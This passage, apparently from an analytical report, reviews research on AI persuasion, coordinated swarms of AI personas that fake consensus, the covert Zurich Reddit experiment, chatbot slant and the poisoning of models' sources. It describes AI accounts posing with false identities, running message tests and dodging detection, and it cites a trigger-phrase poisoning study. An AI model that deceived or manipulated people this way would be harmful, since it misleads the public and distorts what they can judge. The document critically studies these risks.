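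The follow-up also eases a common worry that participants in such experiments may guess what the researchers want and answer accordingly. People are unlikely to do that ten months later, when they may barely remember the conversation. Some of the immediate effect could still be politeness, which would be among the first parts to disappear.

### From attitudes to action

Influence operations usually aim to get people to do something, such as vote, stay at home or join a protest. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether shifts in opinion predict such actions. In the study, AI models tried to persuade 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive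 emails from the organisation behind the petition.

The conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. But the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most did not get the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 conditions of the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies of the second, and neither figure was significantly different from zero. Providing information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures, with an effect of 16.2 points. Combining all the strategies got the most signatures, with an effect of 23.7 points.

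Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that persuading and mobilising people are different processes. In their data, attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while most of the additional signatures came from people who already supported it. Someone who favours nuclear disarmament doesn't need more facts about warheads, but may need to be asked to sign and shown where to do it.

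These correlations compare versions of the AI, not individual people, so they don't show that someone's opinions are unrelated to what that person does. They also rest on very few data points. With eight strategies, the usual approximation gives a confidence interval from about −0.6 to 0.8, which includes a strong positive relationship. And since every strategy increased signing by a similar amount, there was little variation to explain. It is safer to conclude that ranking models by their effect on opinions may not predict which would be best at getting people to act.

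This matters for the expert study because its explanation of AI's advantage is about information and attitudes. AI also outperformed the canvassers at soliciting donations, by a wider relative margin, but possibly for other reasons. Participants rated AI higher than the canvassers on every question, with the largest difference in how much it helped them make a concrete plan to donate.

For security, mobilisation may be the more worrying ability. Someone trying to cause unrest doesn't need to convert anyone if they can find people who are already angry and get them onto the street. But signing a petition takes a minute and carries almost no risk, and nobody has shown that a chatbot can talk people into doing something risky.

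### Objections and replies

The most common objection is that researchers paid the participants for their attention. Hackenburg and colleagues reply that people in the 2025 study could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but stayed for an average of seven exchanges and nine minutes. This suggests that people find such conversations engaging once they start, but it doesn't show that they would start one without being paid. The researchers concede this in all three of their studies and consider it perhaps the most important limit on AI persuasion outside the laboratory.

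Nature Asia points out that participants in the election experiments also knew the AI would try to persuade them. That could have made them more guarded than the targets of a covert campaign, or more cooperative, since they had agreed to take part.

Another limitation is that the conversations were in text, which gives an obvious advantage to a system that writes 294 words in under a second. Face to face, a person can use tone of voice, rapport and reputation. In the expert study, Hackenburg and colleagues reply that much real persuasion takes place through text, since political campaigns send billions of text messages each election cycle. They also cite studies in which video messages were only slightly more persuasive than text. But they accept that their persuaders were all strangers to the participants, and that AI may have no advantage over a friend or a family doctor.

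Each participant also heard from only one persuader, with no opponent to correct a false statistic or present the other side's case. In an election both parties would have access to AI, and their efforts might largely cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that both sides may have equally capable systems, but argue that power could then move to the companies that build them, which could decide what positions their models will argue for. This concern is reasonable, but it doesn't show that AI would shift opinion much in a contested campaign.

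The objection about weak opinions is partly right. The effects on preferences between Trump and Harris were much smaller than those on UK policy issues, as one would expect if people are harder to persuade on subjects they have already thought about. In the expert study, AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. But AI led on all ten issues and in 45 of the 49 subgroups examined, so its advantage over humans doesn't depend on a few obscure topics.

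The studies also aren't fully independent of each other. Kobi Hackenburg, who works at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), is a lead author of three of the four main ones, and Rand is a senior author of both of those from 2025. The teams registered their experiments in advance, and the teams behind the 2025 *Science* paper and the expert study have published their data and code, which makes selective reporting less likely. But the institute doesn't allow the researchers to share most transcripts of the expert study, partly because someone could use them to train persuasive models, so outsiders can't easily check how much of the persuasion relied on flattery, pressure or other manipulative tactics.

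### Ceiling or rising trend

AI has clearly become more persuasive relative to people. According to the expert study, early AI systems were on average no more persuasive than human communicators. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that single messages by GPT-4 were 2 to 3 points more persuasive than those by professional political consultants. In the 2026 experiments, AI beat world champions in conversation.

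It is less clear whether the effect is still growing. The best model in the 2025 study moved opinion by 11.8 points, and the AI systems in the expert study moved it by about 13 or 14. But the conversations in the expert study were longer, all of them used the most effective strategy, and the debaters had picked issues they thought they could argue well. These differences might explain the whole increase. The 2025 study also found no reliable relationship between a model's size and its persuasiveness among models that leading companies had post-trained. The experiments in the expert study ended in May 2026, so they don't cover models released since.

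If the overall trend in the 2025 study held, making models bigger would, by itself, increase their persuasiveness slowly. At 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, getting from 12 points to 20 would take 100,000 times as much. Better post-training could increase persuasiveness with much less additional computing power, as the two versions of GPT-4o show. Making more claims probably has diminishing returns. Going from 12 claims to 37 added about 4 points. If another tripling added the same amount, the next 4 points would take more than 100 claims, more than most people would want to read in 15 minutes.

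Hackenburg and colleagues mention theories of communication that imply a hard limit on how far anyone can be persuaded, but they didn't find that limit in their experiments. They estimated that the best combination of settings would achieve 15.9 points, more than any single model in their study, so there was still some room for improvement in 2025.

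## Coordinated AI accounts and synthetic consensus

Premise 2 is about what many AI systems can do together, which experiments on single conversations don't test. The first half of the premise is that coordinated AI accounts can shape what people think others believe. "Combined capacity" could mean three things here.

AI's combined capacity to manipulate people could simply mean the sum of what individual chatbots do. If one chatbot moves a hundred voters by an average of 5 points, a thousand copies that each talk to a hundred different voters will move a hundred thousand by the same average. The experiments in the previous section measure this effect, and the open question is how many people would talk to the chatbots.

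Accounts can also make each other more effective by interacting. Bots can like each other's posts to inflate their ranking on a platform. One account can raise a doubt, another can answer it, and the first can then say it has changed its mind. Harassment is also more effective when many accounts take part, since a journalist may ignore one insult but leave the platform after ten thousand.

Finally, the opinions people hear can stop being independent. Ten strangers who recommend a restaurant are better evidence than one, because they are unlikely to have all made the same mistake. If the owner wrote all ten recommendations, the reader has one biased opinion and mistakes it for ten independent ones. Even partial dependence reduces the information that a group of opinions provides. If the errors in any two opinions have a correlation of r, then n opinions carry as much information as n/(1 +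 (n − 1)r) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand opinions carry about as much information as ten independent ones.

### What counts as a swarm

Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that:

1. keeps lasting identities and memory;
2. coordinates towards shared objectives while varying its tone and content;
3. adapts in real time to engagement, signals from the platform and human responses;
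4. operates with minimal human oversight; and
5. can work across several platforms.

An old-fashioned bot network that repeats one message on a schedule meets neither the second nor the third condition. A large team of paid commenters could meet every condition except the fourth, so the definition mostly describes the work of such a team, done without the people. The definition doesn't require success, so a swarm counts even if nobody listens to it.

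### How a swarm would work

Suppose an operator wants the people of a port city to oppose a new naval base. The operator's AI agents would first map who replies to whom, pick out communities such as an anglers' forum and a parents' group, and infiltrate each with appeals that suit it. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that the agents could work at the edges of social networks, where mobilisation often begins, rather than in central or influential positions.

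Each agent would have its own persona. One might be an angler complaining about access to the water, another a mother complaining about noise, and a third a pensioner complaining about the cost. Different faces, slang and posting hours would remove much of the similarity that detection software looks for. Schroeder and colleagues think one operator could run thousands of personas this way. Each would handle its own conversations and periodically synchronise with a central program.

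The swarm would also test its messages by showing different versions to different readers, keeping whichever drew more replies, and repeating the process. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that swarms with enough data may run millions of such tests. The size of the audience limits this more than the software does. To tell a reply rate of 10 percent from one of 11 percent by the usual statistical standards, an operator needs about 15,000 readers for each version, so a million such tests would take some 30 billion views. Telling 10 percent from 20 takes only about 200 readers per version. Replies also measure attention, so a message that draws them by provoking an argument may not change anyone's mind.

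AI agents don't get tired or need wages, so they could spend a year in an anglers' forum talking mostly about fishing. Schroeder and colleagues believe that such a sustained presence can gradually change a community's language, symbols and identity.

The personas then create false agreement by objecting to the base in several communities at once and liking each other's posts. The agreement looks even more convincing if some personas appear left-wing and others conservative, because people who normally disagree are unlikely to have copied each other. Schroeder and colleagues warn about this kind of synthetic consensus.

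Most of this is projection, and Schroeder and colleagues usually signal that with "could" or "may". They document several parts of the process, but give no example of a complete swarm at work. Language models have shifted deep-seated beliefs in laboratories, simple bot networks already copy messages to simulate agreement, and private firms sell coordinated influence campaigns at low prices. The whole mechanism depends on the claim that citizens update their opinions "according to peer norms more than evidence", which Schroeder and colleagues state without a hedge or a supporting study.

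### A worked example

False agreement can mislead even a careful reader. Suppose a resident has no idea whether the base would harm the local fishery, so her odds are 1 to 1. She reads the comments under a news story and treats each one as weak, independent evidence. A comment saying that the base would do harm is 1.2 times as likely to appear if this is true as if it is false, so its likelihood ratio is 1.2. She multiplies her odds by 1.2 for each comment that supports the claim and divides them by 1.2 for each comment against it.

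Six real comments for the claim and six against leave her at even odds. The operator then adds eight fake comments in favour, which raise her odds to 1.2⁸, or about 4.3 to 1, a probability of 81 percent. A single fake comment would have raised the probability only from 50 to 55 percent.

She can protect herself by discounting. If she notices that the eight comments come from one source and counts them as a single honest opinion, she ends at 55 percent. Usually, though, she can't tell which comments are fake. Suppose she merely believes that some share s of all the comments are fakes, and that fakes always support the claim. A supporting comment then tells her less, because a fake would appear whether or not the claim was true. If genuine comments split 6 to 5 in favour when the claim is true and 5 to 6 when it is false, the likelihood ratio of a supporting comment falls from 1.2 to

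((1 − s) × 6/11 + s) / ((1 − s) × 5/11 + s).

An opposing comment keeps its full weight. With 14 comments in favour and 6 against, her conclusion depends on her suspicion:

| Share of comments she believes are fake | Odds that the claim is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.3 to 1 | 81% |
| 20% | 1.8 to 1 | 65% |
| 40% | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 60% | 0.6 to 1 | 39% |

Eight of the twenty comments, or 40 percent, are fake. A reader who guesses this share correctly cancels the campaign's effect without identifying any of the fakes, and one who guesses 60 percent ends up leaning against the operator. But if all twenty comments had been genuine, a reader who suspected 40 percent of them would have ignored a real majority of 14 to 6. Schroeder and colleagues point out that some operators may even welcome exposure, because it spreads this kind of doubt.

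The figure of 1.2 is invented, and few people update their beliefs by multiplying ratios. Experiments can test whether people follow apparent majorities at all.

### Evidence that apparent majorities move people

*Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik et al., 2013) tested how false popularity affects voting on a real news site similar to Reddit, where users vote comments up or down. Over five months, the researchers randomly raised or lowered the starting scores of some comments in a set of 101,281. The next person to see a comment with a raised score was 32 percent more likely to vote it up, a relative increase that would turn 5 upvotes per 100 viewers into between 6 and 7. The final ratings of these comments were 25 percent higher on average.

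Lowered scores had no such lasting effect. They attracted more negative votes, but also more positive votes from people who seemed to be correcting the scores. A swarm might therefore do better by praising its own posts than by voting down its opponents' posts.

Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, his own summary of the work, reports little sign that a raised score worked merely by attracting users who tend to vote positively. The same groups of users gave a larger share of positive votes, which suggests that their opinion of the comments had changed. According to MIT News, the herding appeared in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, information technology or general news, and outside experts could not say why. Voting for a comment is also very different from changing one's view of a naval base. The experiment best supports the claim that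 false approval can grow without further work by the operator.

A group's conventions can change more completely. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the members of each random pair saw the same picture of a face and typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then introduced confederates who always used a different name.

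In five groups the confederates made up at most 21 percent of the players, and on average only 6 percent of the other players were using the new name at the end. In the other five they made up 25 to 31 percent, and at least 72 percent of the other players switched. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

A swarm could make up a quarter of a small forum, though nowhere near a quarter of a country's population. In a forum with 60 regular members, an operator could reach that share with 20 fake accounts, or with fewer if they posted more often than everyone else. Centola and colleagues warn that 25 percent is not a universal threshold. The players in their experiment had no attachment to the old name and lost money whenever they failed to match their partner, whereas someone who opposes a naval base loses nothing when a stranger supports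 it. The experiment fits norms, such as which insults a forum tolerates or whether members feel able to defend an unpopular view, better than it fits beliefs. Their model predicted that only a slightly larger minority would be needed to move people who were biased towards the existing convention, but the experiment did not test this.

Together, the two experiments make it plausible that synthetic consensus can change what looks popular and what seems normal to say. They offer much less evidence that it changes people's considered political opinions.

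### Groups of AI agents

More recent research has looked for similar effects in populations consisting only of AI agents. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, simulated groups of 50 agents using nine language models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions. At each step, the program showed one agent a list of all the others' opinions and asked which opinion in the pair it supported.

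Let m be the balance of opinion in the group, from −1 if everyone supports B to +1 if everyone supports A. The researchers found that nearly all the results fitted one equation for the probability that an agent chooses A:

P(m) = ½[tanh(β(m + h)) + 1]

Here β measures how strongly the model follows the majority, and h measures its own preference for A. With illustrative values of β = 2 and h = 0.1, an agent chooses A 60 percent of the time when the group is evenly split, but only 6 percent of the time when nine in ten of the others support B. A group can therefore remain stuck on B even though every member slightly prefers A, provided β is above 1 and the preference is weak enough. Google's Gemma 3 27B met these conditions for more than 60 percent of the opinion pairs, and the ChatGPT model tested met them for about 30 percent.

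De Marzo and colleagues then added stubborn agents that never changed their opinion, and later removed them. On one question about gender, 35 stubborn agents shifted a group of 50 ordinary agents to their opinion, and the shift lasted after they were removed. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. For some opinion pairs, the calculated threshold for shifting a group was below 10 percent.

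These figures describe AI agents and are not estimates for humans. The agents had no memory, even of their own previous opinion, received almost no information besides the list of other agents' views, and could choose only between two labels. People remember why they hold an opinion, have interests at stake, talk to friends outside the forum and rarely see everyone's position at once. A model trained to follow the context it receives may well conform more than a person would, or less on subjects where its training gave it a strong preference.

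The results apply more directly to AI agents that read one another's posts, including the members of a swarm. De Marzo and colleagues cite 2025 work by Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli in which language models developed shared conventions by interacting. Schroeder and colleagues cite the same work to suggest that a swarm's norms could shift until it abandons its designers' limits. That could be dangerous, but it would also make the swarm unreliable for its operator.

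Researchers could test how people respond by showing them the same arguments from either one account or twenty, and telling some of those who see twenty that one operator controls them all. The difference in responses between one account and twenty would measure the effect of apparent agreement, and the disclosure would show how much of that effect depends on deception.

### The Zurich experiment

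The best-known covert test of AI comments on real users ran from November 2024 to March 2025 on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. People post an opinion there, invite others to challenge it, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their view. Researchers at the University of Zurich answered posts with AI-written comments.

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' unpublished summary, describes their method. For each post, language models wrote 16 candidate replies, another model judged them in a knockout tournament, and an account posted the winner after a researcher had checked it. The researchers randomly assigned each post a generic reply, a reply tailored to the poster's inferred age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics, or a reply from a model trained on past successful comments. The tailored replies won a delta 18 percent of the time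 and the generic ones 17 percent, so tailoring again seems to have added very little. Replies from the specially trained model won a delta 9 percent of the time, and human comments 3 percent.

These results suggest that AI can persuade people who are not paid to listen, which partly answers the most common objection to the laboratory experiments. But the comparison with humans is weak. The researchers randomized only the type of AI reply, and the human figure came from ordinary users who chose what to answer and did not submit the best of 16 drafts. The researchers also discarded 583 of their 1,061 posts because users had since deleted them. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or 7.7 percent, which is more than twice the human rate but far below 18 percent. The two percentages cover different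 sets of comments, and nobody can reconcile them properly without a full paper. A delta may also mean only that a user conceded a point, and these users had asked for counterarguments.

The accounts often used false identities. They posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments after Reddit allowed the moderators to release them. In 43 percent, the account claimed some identity, and in 67 percent it either claimed one or referred to someone else's. The larger figure is a poor measure of manipulation because it included passing mentions of groups such as "teenagers". The experiment also cannot show whether the false identities helped persuade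 readers, because it had no comparison group of comments that disclosed their origin.

The 1,532 AI comments were spread over 1,515 discussions, so nearly every discussion contained just one. The experiment therefore tested deceptive AI accounts individually, not their combined capacity, and provides hardly any evidence about synthetic consensus.

The experiment is also unlikely to lead to a better-documented study soon. The researchers had not asked the forum's users or moderators for consent, and the project leader received a formal warning. The university told 404 Media that the results would not be published (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*).

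### Rivals, diminishing returns and detection

Sceptics can accept that false agreement sometimes works and still doubt that it would have much effect overall, partly because rival operators may cancel each other out. In the worked example, eight fake comments on each side would leave the resident at even odds. But rivals cancel out only if they are equally strong and reach the same readers. Schroeder and colleagues doubt that well-meaning swarms could match malicious ones, because feeds tend to reward outrage and honest operators can't use deception.

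Fake accounts make it harder to see what real people think, even when both sides use the same number of them. If nine real people support a claim and three oppose it, and each side adds eight fakes, readers see 17 comments against 11, and apparent support falls from 75 percent to 61 percent.

Additional fake comments also have less and less effect. The first eight raise the resident's probability by 31 percentage points, the next eight by 14 and the eight after that by 4. Readers would probably also become suspicious if every thread filled with agreement. An operator can respond by sending the extra accounts to other threads. Where there is a tipping point, as in the naming experiment, adding confederates achieves almost nothing until one more changes the outcome.

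The objection about detection is stronger. Investigators can compare accounts in pairs, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of accounts. Ten accounts form 45 pairs, while a thousand form 499,500. A swarm can vary its wording and timing, but its accounts must agree on something to produce consensus, and that agreement leaves evidence.

The Zurich experiment shows that software can flag AI accounts when users do not. The researchers report that no user voiced a suspicion that AI had written the accounts' comments. Yet Reddit's automatic spam filters eventually "shadowbanned" 21 of the 34 accounts, hiding their posts without notifying them, according to a 404 Media report that Administrata reposted. The bans did not expose the experiment, and the moderators learned of it from the researchers.

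Once AI rewords every post, investigators have to rely on signs such as shared themes, timing and targets. Scala (2026), in *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation*, points out that real protest movements can show similar patterns. A thousand residents angry about a naval base will post similar complaints in the same week. If a platform sets its filters strictly enough to catch a careful swarm of AI accounts, it will also silence some of those residents.

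## Influence through widely used chatbots

The second half of premise 2 is that AI systems together can shape what people learn from their sources of information. Unlike a swarm, which has to find an audience and hide who runs it, popular chatbots already have an audience, so influencing people through them doesn't require fake accounts. A chatbot's answers might be slanted by an accident of training, by its owner's choice, or by outsiders who have corrupted the material it draws on.

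### How many people ask

More than a billion people use chatbots, according to the American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?*. About half of U.S. adults use them, and about 42 percent of those users search for information with them, according to a Pew survey reported in NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). Taken at face value, these figures mean that about a fifth of U.S. adults search for information with chatbots. Another survey, reported in AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny*, found that two in five Americans had used AI tools to look for election information. This larger figure may include people who read the AI summaries that search engines now place above their results.

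The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report* for 2025 found that 7 percent of people across 48 countries and territories used chatbots for news each week. That share has probably grown since. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues estimated in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) that 13 percent of eligible British voters consulted a chatbot about their vote in the week before the 2024 general election.

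In the survey that AFP describes, 60 percent of respondents had little or no trust in AI tools to be unbiased about candidates.

### Slant that nobody ordered

Influence is correlated when it pushes many people the same way because they consult the same system, whether or not anyone intends it. Human advisers are biased too, but in different directions. Suppose a country's voters consult 10,000 independent advisers, each of whom typically moves clients by 2 percentage points in a random direction. Most of these shifts cancel out, and the typical average shift is 2/√10,000, or 0.02 points. If everyone instead consults a single assistant with a 2-point slant, the average shift is the full 2 points.

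Competition between assistants helps only if their slants differ. With n equally popular assistants whose slants have a correlation of r, the typical average shift is

2 × √((1 + (n − 1)r)/n).

For five assistants, this is 0.9 points if their slants are unrelated and 1.5 points if the correlation is 0.5.

Factual errors, at least, seem to vary a lot between assistants. In October 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good put voters' questions to seven AI products. NPR reports that 5.9 percent of the answers about how to vote contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question, and Claude and Copilot produced three quarters of the clear errors. Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the study used a developers' interface. The researchers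 replied that the ordinary website gave comparable results. If one chatbot gave a wrong deadline, many of its users could miss their chance to vote, but users of another chatbot would probably not get the same error.

A chatbot's political slant can also change users' opinions. In *Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2025), 299 Democrats and Republicans talked to a liberal, conservative or neutral model before giving their opinion on little-known issues or dividing up a city budget. Those who talked to a partisan model moved towards its side, even when it opposed their own. But the researchers had instructed the models to be partisan and had chosen issues on which few people had firm views. A mild slant left over from training would probably have a smaller effect, especially on familiar questions.

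*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 participants. Chatbots that agreed with people made their political attitudes more extreme and more certain, which pushes opposing camps further apart. Chatbots that disagreed made people's attitudes less extreme and less certain.

Chatbots can also reinforce users' existing preferences. NPR asked five chatbots for voting recommendations while posing as a liberal, an independent and a conservative. All five refused at first. After NPR said the user was in a hurry, four gave the liberal and conservative users lists of candidates who matched their politics.

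Correlated influence can also reach people who never use a chatbot. Marchal and colleagues cite an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9 percent of published US news articles. If many newsrooms use the same few models, readers of different newspapers may encounter the same omissions.

It is doubtful whether any of this is manipulation when nobody ordered it. A wrong registration deadline is a mistake. Noggle's definition requires an attempt, so it excludes an accidental slant. Klenk's definition covers flattery that training has rewarded, but not obviously a slant that a model absorbed from its sources. The hidden-influence account covers more cases, because users can't easily see a slant in a single answer. But it would also count a textbook as manipulative if its author had never noticed his own bias.

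Responsibility becomes clearer once someone knows about the slant. If a company discovers that its assistant favours one party and keeps quiet because it likes the result, it is deliberately using hidden influence. Until someone knows, correlated influence is better described as a shared error, which can still do serious harm but doesn't by itself support a claim of manipulation.

### Control by the owner

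Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to users on the social network X. On 14 May 2025, it began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about unrelated subjects, including baseball. xAI said the next day that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a chatbot. According to xAI, the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and violated the company's policies. xAI did not name the person. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and monitor the bot around the clock.

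Outsiders cannot check this account of the cause. If it is accurate, one person could use a short instruction, without any retraining, to change what a widely used chatbot told the public. Users noticed within hours because the topic was so out of place. A change that affected only answers about South Africa would have been much harder to notice. The episode is evidence that an owner can change a chatbot's answers, but nobody has shown that it changed anyone's opinion.

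Publishing the prompts helps outsiders detect slant introduced there, but not slant introduced through training or the choice of search results. OpenAI's election policy states that ChatGPT is designed not to manipulate users or hide relevant viewpoints. NPR found that SpaceX, which now owns Grok, had published no such policy before the 2026 midterms. Even when a company has a good policy, someone has to test the chatbot's answers to know whether they comply with it.

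A government can influence a chatbot without owning it. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a study in *Nature* that found models gave more positive answers about China's government in Chinese than in English. The researchers think the cause is state control of the media, which produces much of the Chinese text that models learn from. They found the same pattern in other countries with little media freedom. Beijing may have controlled its press for entirely domestic reasons and influenced foreign chatbots by accident.

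### Outsiders who corrupt the sources

LLM grooming means publishing material so that language models will absorb or retrieve it and repeat it to users. The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a centrally run set of pro-Kremlin websites that publishes more than 3 million articles a year in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, which proposed the idea of LLM grooming in 2025, thought the sites' main audience was software because they were so awkward for human readers. The Czech site Centrum.cz reports in *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* that a journalist at the German broadcaster NDR reached the same conclusion about the network's German site, which has published over 800,000 articles in three years.

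This is reasonable but indirect evidence of intent. The operators might also want to fill search results or impress whoever pays them. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) points out that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

Propaganda can enter a chatbot's answers through training or through retrieval. In training, the text changes the model itself. In retrieval, the chatbot searches the web when a user asks something and summarises what it finds, so a false article can affect answers within hours. Centrum.cz cites research by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute as evidence that 250 documents are enough to get information into a model of any size. In that experiment, the documents trained models to write gibberish when they encountered a trigger phrase. It doesn't show that 250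 articles can make a model assert something that many other sources contradict.

### Why the audits disagree

Researchers test for grooming by asking chatbots about known false claims and counting how often the answers repeat them. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, found that chatbots repeated the Pravda network's claims in 33 percent of answers. A month later, Alyukov and colleagues asked four chatbots 13 questions, repeating each question four times from each of two countries. Of the 416 answers, 5 percent supported the false claim.

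The results of later audits vary just as much. The think tank Demos tested five models on 50 claims from a Russian organisation under EU and US sanctions. Lasi.lv's *Pētījums*, a Latvian news report, gives the results. The highest rate comes from GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), which tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large.

| Audit | Claims behind the questions | Result |
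|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | Pravda network claims | 33% repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 10 narrow claims and 3 widely debunked ones | 5% supported the claim |
| Lasi.lv on Demos, July 2026 | 50 claims from one sanctioned organisation | 16.6% could help spread the claim |
| NPR with NewsGuard, July 2026 | 15 recent claims spread by Russia, China or Iran | About 25% did not fully debunk the claim |
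| GDI, October 2026 | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | About 70% repeated the claim, with or without a caveat |

Much of the difference comes from the choice of topics. When reliable sources haven't covered a subject, a chatbot has little to draw on except the sites that have. Researchers call this gap a data void. Alyukov and colleagues found 34 answers that cited the Pravda network, all in response to narrow questions that closely matched the network's stories. No answers about the three widely debunked claims cited it. GDI asked only about data voids, so its high rate is unsurprising.

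Audits also differ in what they count as repeating a claim. GDI asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and said it could find no independent confirmation, but GDI still counted the answer as repetition. Among answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true in 28 percent and Mistral in 48 percent. Those are about 20 and 34 percent of all their answers, far below the roughly 70 percent that GDI counted as repetition.

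The wording of a question matters too. *Top AI chatbots are beginning to spew Russian propaganda, report warns* (Sankaran, 2024) describes an earlier NewsGuard audit that used neutral questions, questions that assumed the falsehood was true, and openly malicious requests for disinformation. The malicious requests test whether a model will help a propagandist, so their results don't reliably show what an ordinary user will read.

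The model version also matters. OpenAI objected that Demos had tested a retired model that was available only to developers and never part of ChatGPT.

Suppose chatbots never repeat widely debunked claims but repeat 30 percent of obscure false ones. An audit of obscure claims would report a rate of 30 percent, and an audit with equal numbers of each would report 15 percent. If only one in a thousand questions from real users concerned an obscure false claim, 0.03 percent of answers would repeat one. All three figures would be correct, but only the last would show how often users encounter false claims, which none of these audits measured.

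The American Sunlight Project estimated how often chatbots give Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine to people in the European Union. It combined the share of people who use chatbots for news, the popularity of Ukraine as a search topic, the number of answers per visit and the share of answers under Russian influence. It estimated at least 500,000 such answers each month, or roughly one for every 900 residents. An error in any of the four factors would distort the total, and the audits show how uncertain the last one is. The estimate also doesn't measure how many readers believed the answers.

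Alyukov and colleagues conclude that data voids explain their results better than grooming does. They argue that successful grooming should produce citations across all kinds of questions. But the two explanations are compatible, because a propagandist would do best to publish where nobody else has. The researchers accept that someone may create a void deliberately. An invented event always starts as a data void, since honest reporters have had no reason to write about it. Crovitz, in *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*, also blames data voids, although he is NewsGuard's co-chief executive. The remaining disagreement is mostly about intent and how often ordinary users ask such questions.

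People may ask chatbots about local politics most often. NPR's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, when asked which candidates in a Michigan congressional district cared about affordability, listed the Democrat Sean McCann first. It cited the *Kalamazoo Beacon*, a supposed local news site that had published 16 stories, all about McCann. Nobody has established who runs the site. It appeared in ChatGPT's answer with far fewer articles than the Pravda network publishes.

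### The Talarico case

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, an X account with few followers posted two videos of a man who claimed to be a former student of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate. The man accused Talarico of sexual misconduct. The videos were fake and probably AI-generated, and researchers attributed them to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group. Fifteen suspected bots shared the post at once, and three large accounts shared it about 12 hours later, according to KPBS's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026). One video had about 857,000 views within 24 hours.

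Almost a day after the videos appeared, NewsGuard asked AI tools whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. AI Overview, the summary at the top of Google's search results, also repeated it, citing pages that did not mention the matter. A bare "yes" would have been literally true, since the man in the video did accuse Talarico, but it would have misled any reader who wasn't told that the accuser was an impostor.

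Reliable information soon became available. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026), published on 21 October, reported that the real former student said he was not the man in the video. Google told AFP that its systems had soon updated. Microsoft said that little reliable information was available when the question was first asked, and that Copilot later identified the claim as fabricated. When AFP repeated the test after fact-checkers had widely debunked the story, the tools cited the fact-checkers. Microsoft's explanation is plausible but incomplete, because a chatbot can say that it has found no independent confirmation, as Claude did about Volnoye.

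No published evidence shows that the chatbots' answers or the videos changed any votes. Talarico won the seat on 3 November (Cobler, 2026, *Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic Democratic breakthrough*). His lead was wider than the polls had suggested, according to IBTimes UK's *James Talarico Declares 'Tonight We Defeated Goliath' After Historic Texas Senate Win* (2026). So the smear did not lose him the election, though he might have won by slightly more without it. Any effect would be hard to find in a race with nearly $590 million of advertising.

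The Council on Foreign Relations argues that the chatbots gave the claim authority by presenting it as an answer, and helped it reach far more people than a social media post could. The point about authority is reasonable, but the article gives no figures for reach. Google and Microsoft could settle the question of reach by publishing how many people asked about the accusation before the correction and what answers they received. The Council also doubts that Storm-1516 was targeting chatbots. If it wasn't, the case shows that ordinary social media propaganda can get into AI answers without grooming.

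### When chatbots correct people

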